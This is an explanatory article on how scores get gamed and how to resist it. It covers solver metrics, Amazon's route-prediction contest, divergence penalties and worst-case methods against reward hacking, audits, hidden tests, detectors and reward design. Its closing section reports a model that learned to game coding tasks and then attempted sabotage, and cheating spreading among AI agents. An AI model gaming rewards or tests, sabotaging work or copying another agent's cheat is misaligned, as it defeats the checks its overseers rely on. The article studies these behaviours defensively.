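The software that plans delivery routes has its own trade-off between quality and speed. A solver, meaning a program that searches for a good route, typically finds a poor one quickly and improves it while time remains. The primal integral, which Berthold introduced, scores the whole search. Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral*, explain that it starts from the gap between the solver's route and the best one known:

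gap = (length of route − best known length) ÷ length of route

A 100-kilometre route has a gap of 10% if the best known route is 90 kilometres. The gap is 100% until the solver finds a valid route. The primal integral multiplies each gap by the number of seconds it lasts and adds the results. Lower scores are better.

| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| First route | after 1 second | after 20 seconds |
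| Gap from then on | 10% | 1% |
| Score over 60 seconds | 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9 | 20 + 40 × 0.01 = 20.4 |
| Score over 600 seconds | 1 + 599 × 0.1 = 60.9 | 20 + 580 × 0.01 = 25.8 |

A wins if the time limit is below 210 seconds, and B wins if it is above. The limit therefore has the same role as the weight on time in a weighted sum.

Dividing the score by the time limit gives the average gap a user would face if they interrupted the solver at a random moment. This average suits a dispatcher who may need a route at any time. If the van always leaves after exactly 60 seconds, only the final route matters, and B's is much better.

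The result also depends on the penalty for having no route. The DIMACS vehicle-routing challenge, a competition for solvers, used an averaged version of the primal integral, which *Routing Arena* (2023) also describes. A solver with no route was scored as if its route were 10% longer than the best known, and any route worse than that counted as no route. The competition divided the gap by the best known length instead of the solver's own, which gives Solver A a gap of 11%. A would therefore score 10, the same as a solver that found nothing. B would score 4.0 over 60 seconds and win.

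Rascoussier and colleagues prefer to drop the threshold and divide the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths. Having no route still counts as 1, but moderate gaps shrink by about half, so A would stay ahead of B until about 400 seconds. In their tests on routing problems, this formula and a variant of Berthold's ranked the solvers identically, while a threshold reversed one ranking. In 12 comparisons, solvers with similar scores differed materially in their final routes or in how often they reached a target, so Rascoussier and colleagues recommend also reporting the final gap and the curves.

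A separate program also checks every route and recalculates its length. Some solvers work with a simplified version of the problem and produce routes that break the real constraints. Without the check, a solver could score well by quickly returning routes that no van could follow.

### Amazon's routing challenge

A valid, short route may still be a poor one to drive. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) reports that Amazon's drivers often depart from the routes its software plans. Drivers may know where they can park or which entrance is open, and a planner that minimises distance will miss this unless the data includes it.

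In 2021, Amazon therefore ran a competition with a different objective. Teams had to predict the order in which a driver would make the stops on a route. Amazon released 6,112 routes that experienced drivers had followed, which planning experts had graded as high (2,718), medium (3,292) or low (102) quality. Of the 229 teams that entered, 48 qualified for the final round, in which the organisers scored their programs on 3,072 hidden routes, according to *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021).

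*Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) gives the score for each route:

route score = sequence deviation × travel-weighted edit cost ÷ number of edits

A route's score is its sequence deviation multiplied by the average penalty per edit. Sequence deviation runs from 0, for a sequence identical to the driver's, to 1. The edits are the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the program's route into the driver's, and each carries a larger penalty if the stops involved are far apart. Visiting a distant district at the wrong point therefore raises the score much more than swapping two neighbouring houses. A route with a deviation of 0.1 and an average penalty of 0.5 scores 0.05. The final score is the average over all routes, and lower is better.

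This score doesn't require assigning weights to parking, safety and everything else drivers consider. It is also hard to improve by skipping work, because a route that leaves out stops no longer matches the driver's. But a program that found a better route than the driver's would score worse than one that copied the driver's mistakes.

Drivers started from a route computed by Amazon's planner and adjusted it on the way, so their routes weren't independent of the planner. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* suggests that the broad pattern of the routes probably came from Amazon's algorithms and the local changes from drivers. Part of the contest was therefore to work out what Amazon's software did. The order in which a van visited its delivery zones was an important part of the broad pattern.

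Matching the usual order of zones may not capture much of what made a route good. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) found that drivers broke this order almost as often on high-quality routes as on medium-quality ones. The rates for two kinds of violation were 0.071% and 0.168% on high-quality routes, and 0.073% and 0.178% on medium-quality ones. Differences this small leave most of the experts' grading unexplained. When a program's route differs from the driver's, the score doesn't show whether the change is a mistake or an improvement. Amazon would have to send drivers out on the new route to find out.

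## Limits on optimisation and checks on the measure

Amazon's contest scored routes only by how closely they matched a driver's. A milder approach lets a system raise its score but penalises it for moving away from a reference policy, which is existing behaviour that the designer trusts. The reference might be how people drive or how a language model answered before reinforcement learning.

### Measuring the distance from a reference

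Two measures of distance are common. If *q* is the reference policy's probability of a behaviour and *p* is the new policy's, then, summing over all behaviours,

KL divergence = sum of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

chi-squared divergence (χ²) = sum of *p*² ÷ *q*, minus 1

In Gans's example, the untrained model gave answers A and B 49% of the time each, and gave C, which was the worst answer but earned the highest reward, 2% of the time.

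| New policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| Half A, half C | 1.62 | 12.0 |
| Always C | 3.91 | 49 |

Under KL, the penalty for switching entirely to C is 5.5 times the penalty for switching to A. Under chi-squared, it is 47 times as large. A chi-squared penalty therefore does more than a KL penalty to discourage behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows, where nobody has had much chance to check the proxy.

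Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this kind of penalty. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r*, above zero, across everything the reference policy does. Then

true gain ≥ (1 ÷ *r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the reference policy and expressed in standard deviations. The formula suggests training on the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − *r*²), so the penalty is stronger when the correlation is weaker.

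In Gans's example, *r* is 0.88 and λ comes to 0.034. The best policy under this penalty gives A 95% of the time and C 5%, for an average quality of 0.875. The formula guarantees at least 0.83. A KL penalty can reach 0.862, but only if the designer finds the right strength by trial.

The guarantee depends on knowing *r*, which requires measuring true quality on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. If the sample contained only A and B, a reviewer would estimate *r* as 1 and set the penalty to zero, and full optimisation would then produce only C.

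### What the penalty prevents and what it costs

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies reach each situation as well as what they do there. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

They tried six versions of the penalty, using either KL or chi-squared, and tested each at several strengths. The table gives the true reward, for which higher is better:

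| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Best of the six penalties | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

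In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars shared a road with human drivers. The score was average speed, a proxy for the true goal of short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads. This raised the average speed because traffic on the main road flowed freely, but the cars stuck on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

The penalties also held back real improvement. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the best penalty achieved about 85% of the gain that training on the true reward would have brought. In the pandemic simulation, where the policy set lockdown rules and the proxy left out their political consequences, the best penalty achieved only 21%. These figures are favourable because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, and a designer who could measure the true reward that well would have little need for a proxy.

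A penalty on distance applies equally to rare exploits and rare good ideas. If C had been the best of Gans's three answers, a penalty of the same strength would still have held it to about 5%. The chi-squared divergence is infinite for any policy that does something the reference policy never does. The method therefore suits modest improvements to an acceptable system but is poorly suited to searching for new designs.

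Designers can also limit the search by stopping it early, as under Karwowski and colleagues' rule, or by giving a reward for reaching a standard and nothing for exceeding it. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) recommends the second option for some sales bonuses, since staff who have met their target have less reason to pester customers. But a limit can itself become a target. After regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible.

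### Preparing for the worst plausible goal

Many different true goals could have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They show that this amounts to maximising

*r* × gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − gain²)

where the gain is in the proxy. The first term is the improvement that the correlation supports. The second assumes that any movement away from the reference that the proxy gain doesn't account for does as much harm as it could. In Gans's example, this holds C to 4.5% and gives a quality of 0.878.

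The researchers compared their method with Laidlaw and colleagues'. Their figures are in standard deviations relative to the reference policy:

| Task | True gain, Laidlaw's method | True gain, worst-case method | Worst case, Laidlaw's method | Worst case, worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

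The new method always did better in the worst case, as expected, because that is what it trains on. The extra protection came with lower true reward in traffic and for the chatbot. The enormous negative figures come from behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows, where a goal chosen to do harm can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, so they are weak evidence of what would probably happen.

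The method is also sensitive to the value of *r* the designer assumes. In traffic, Liu and colleagues report results for values from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, and the trained policy beat the reference only at 0.3 and 0.4. They chose 0.3 because it had the best worst case, which a designer can calculate without seeing the true reward. That choice worked well here, but a designer who guessed *r* would probably have made traffic worse.

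### More measures, guardrails and audits

A designer can also make a score harder to game by adding measures of whatever it leaves out. A school rated only on reading and arithmetic has an incentive to drop science and art, and Manheim argues that even a crude measure of those subjects would reduce the pressure to drop them. But extra measures help little if the same trick raises them all. Testing more subjects doesn't stop pupils from cheating, and it takes up more teaching time.

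A guardrail measure must not get worse, but nobody tries to improve it. For example, a team that wants faster answers could use accuracy as a guardrail and launch only changes that don't lower it. Small losses are hard to detect, though. Suppose a change lowers accuracy from 90% to 89%, and the team compares 1,000 answers from before with 1,000 from after. A standard one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the drop only 18% of the time. Ten such changes would lower accuracy to 80%, so the team should also compare the current system with the original from time to time.

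Auditors can examine a few cases thoroughly when examining all of them would cost too much. Suppose a faked answer earns 1 point unless an audit catches it, in which case it loses *F* points. If auditors check a random 5% of answers, *F* must be at least 19 to make faking unprofitable on average. If they recognise only half of the fakes they check, *F* must be at least 39. Auditors also need to check answers against the true goal, since repeating the original test would miss the same faults.

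Manheim describes several ways to keep people from preparing for a measure. Designers can keep it secret, choose some of its weights at random, or settle the weights after the work is finished. All of them weaken the link between good work and reward. People may reasonably object to losing a bonus under a rule they couldn't see, and a manager who sets the weights afterwards can favour friends. Publishing in advance how random weights will be drawn would prevent that favouritism, though the result could still seem unfair. Settling the weights late also gives people less useful feedback. These drawbacks are smaller when the optimiser is a training algorithm, because there are no workers who might share what they learn about the measure or lose trust in it.

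Secret measures leak as people see who gets rewarded. Manheim suggests using a secret measure once and then changing it, as schools do with exam questions. If a measure distorts the work too much, an organisation can stop basing pay on it and use it only to find out who needs help.

### Undisclosed tests and automatic detection

Hidden tests exposed the faulty GPU programs described earlier. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models how an AI developer responds when an evaluator uses undisclosed tests. A developer that knows the list of tasks does best by training for those tasks alone. If the evaluator keeps the list private and draws a task at random, the developer does best by improving on every task it thinks might appear, including any the evaluator has never thought of.

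Repeated use gives the secret away. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss from the developer's specialising is at most

4*B* × tasks revealed ÷ (tasks revealed + tasks in total)

where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. With 400 tasks in total and 8 revealed each week, this limit rises to 0.67*B* after ten weeks. After 17 weeks it exceeds *B*, the largest loss possible, and so says nothing useful. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each published score noisier.

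Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation based on AI models' answers to a multiple-choice exam. The loss kept growing when the evaluator's choice of tasks stayed the same, but it peaked and then fell when the evaluator kept adding tasks from neglected areas. The simulated developer behaved as the theory assumes, so the simulation doesn't show how real companies respond. Private tests also make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's work.

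Software can look for signs of gaming during training, such as a proxy that rises while the true result doesn't. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors and ran them on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, mostly games and simulated robots. On the 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, the detectors caught 81.7% of the gaming, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. If gaming were a tenth as common and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, at most 27% of alarms would be correct.

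The evidence is weaker for the other episodes because no expert labelled them. The researchers instead counted an episode as gaming when at least three of their own detectors agreed, a method they acknowledge is circular. Their countermeasures reduced gaming by up to 54.6% and performance by 9.1%, but only in controlled experiments. The three application studies, which covered recommendations, competitive games and robotics, were also simulations. Shihab and colleagues expect the trade-off to be harder in practice, partly because systems may adapt to the detectors.

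### Designing a score for a car journey

Finding a gap in a score before training takes less effort than catching a system exploiting it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure for non-specialists, using a car journey as the example.

The designer begins by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. Avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, so saving time is the real objective. This keeps the score from dictating methods, since a route through light traffic may still be slow. The designer then chooses something measurable for each objective:

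| First thoughts | Underlying objective | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and construction | Save time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, use little fuel | Save money | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Avoid collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Avoid discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

If a measure is easy to game, Shi and Knox recommend adding others until the only way to do well on all of them is to do roughly what the designer wants. Peak acceleration, for example, needs other measures alongside it, because a car could keep it low by braking so gently that it hits a pedestrian.

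Next, the designer draws a diagram of which measures affect which and removes any measure whose direct causes are all already accounted for in the score. For example, if passenger satisfaction depends only on trip duration and jerk, and the score includes both, the designer can drop the satisfaction survey. An algorithm finds the cheapest set of measures that still accounts for the rest.

This step could make gaming easier. The diagram describes how journeys work now, but an optimised car might upset passengers in a way the diagram doesn't include, such as dropping them off across a busy road. The designer would be wise to keep the survey as a guardrail measure.

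The designer then sets the weights by asking people to choose between imaginary journeys. Suppose a minute saved is worth between nothing and $1. Someone who prefers a 20-minute trip for $15 to a 30-minute trip for $10 values a minute at more than 50 cents. The designer next tests 75 cents, and seven questions narrow the range to less than a cent. With more measures, each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of measures.

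The answers can never conflict, because each question concerns only the weights that earlier answers left open. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that someone who answers the first question carelessly rules out the right value for good, and no later answer will reveal the mistake. Repeating a few early questions at the end would be an easy check.

The result is a weighted sum, so enough saved time can make up for any amount of danger. A limit on danger that applies however much time is saved would prevent this.

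Shi and Knox's method ends once the weights are chosen, and they report no experiments, so the designer also has to plan a test. Manheim recommends imagining how people would game a measure before adopting it. For the car, the designer could score a few useless policies by hand, such as staying parked. A parked car costs nothing to run, avoids collisions and gives no one a rough ride, so it may outscore every moving car if the score counts duration only for completed trips. Once the score passes such checks, the designer can train a system briefly, then examine a random sample of journeys and the guardrail measures before training it further.

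### When gaming spreads

Loopholes in a score can do more harm than awarding undeserved points. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to game coding tasks in training also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. When the training prompt presented gaming as acceptable, the model still learned to game the tasks, but the other misconduct largely disappeared. One possible explanation is that a model that games a task against instructions learns to break rules more generally. Changing the prompt limits this spread but doesn't make the score harder to game.

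Gaming can also spread between systems, as Vaid (November 2026) found with cheating among AI agents. A quality gate that rejects a cheat may therefore come too late if other agents have already seen the cheat and can copy it.
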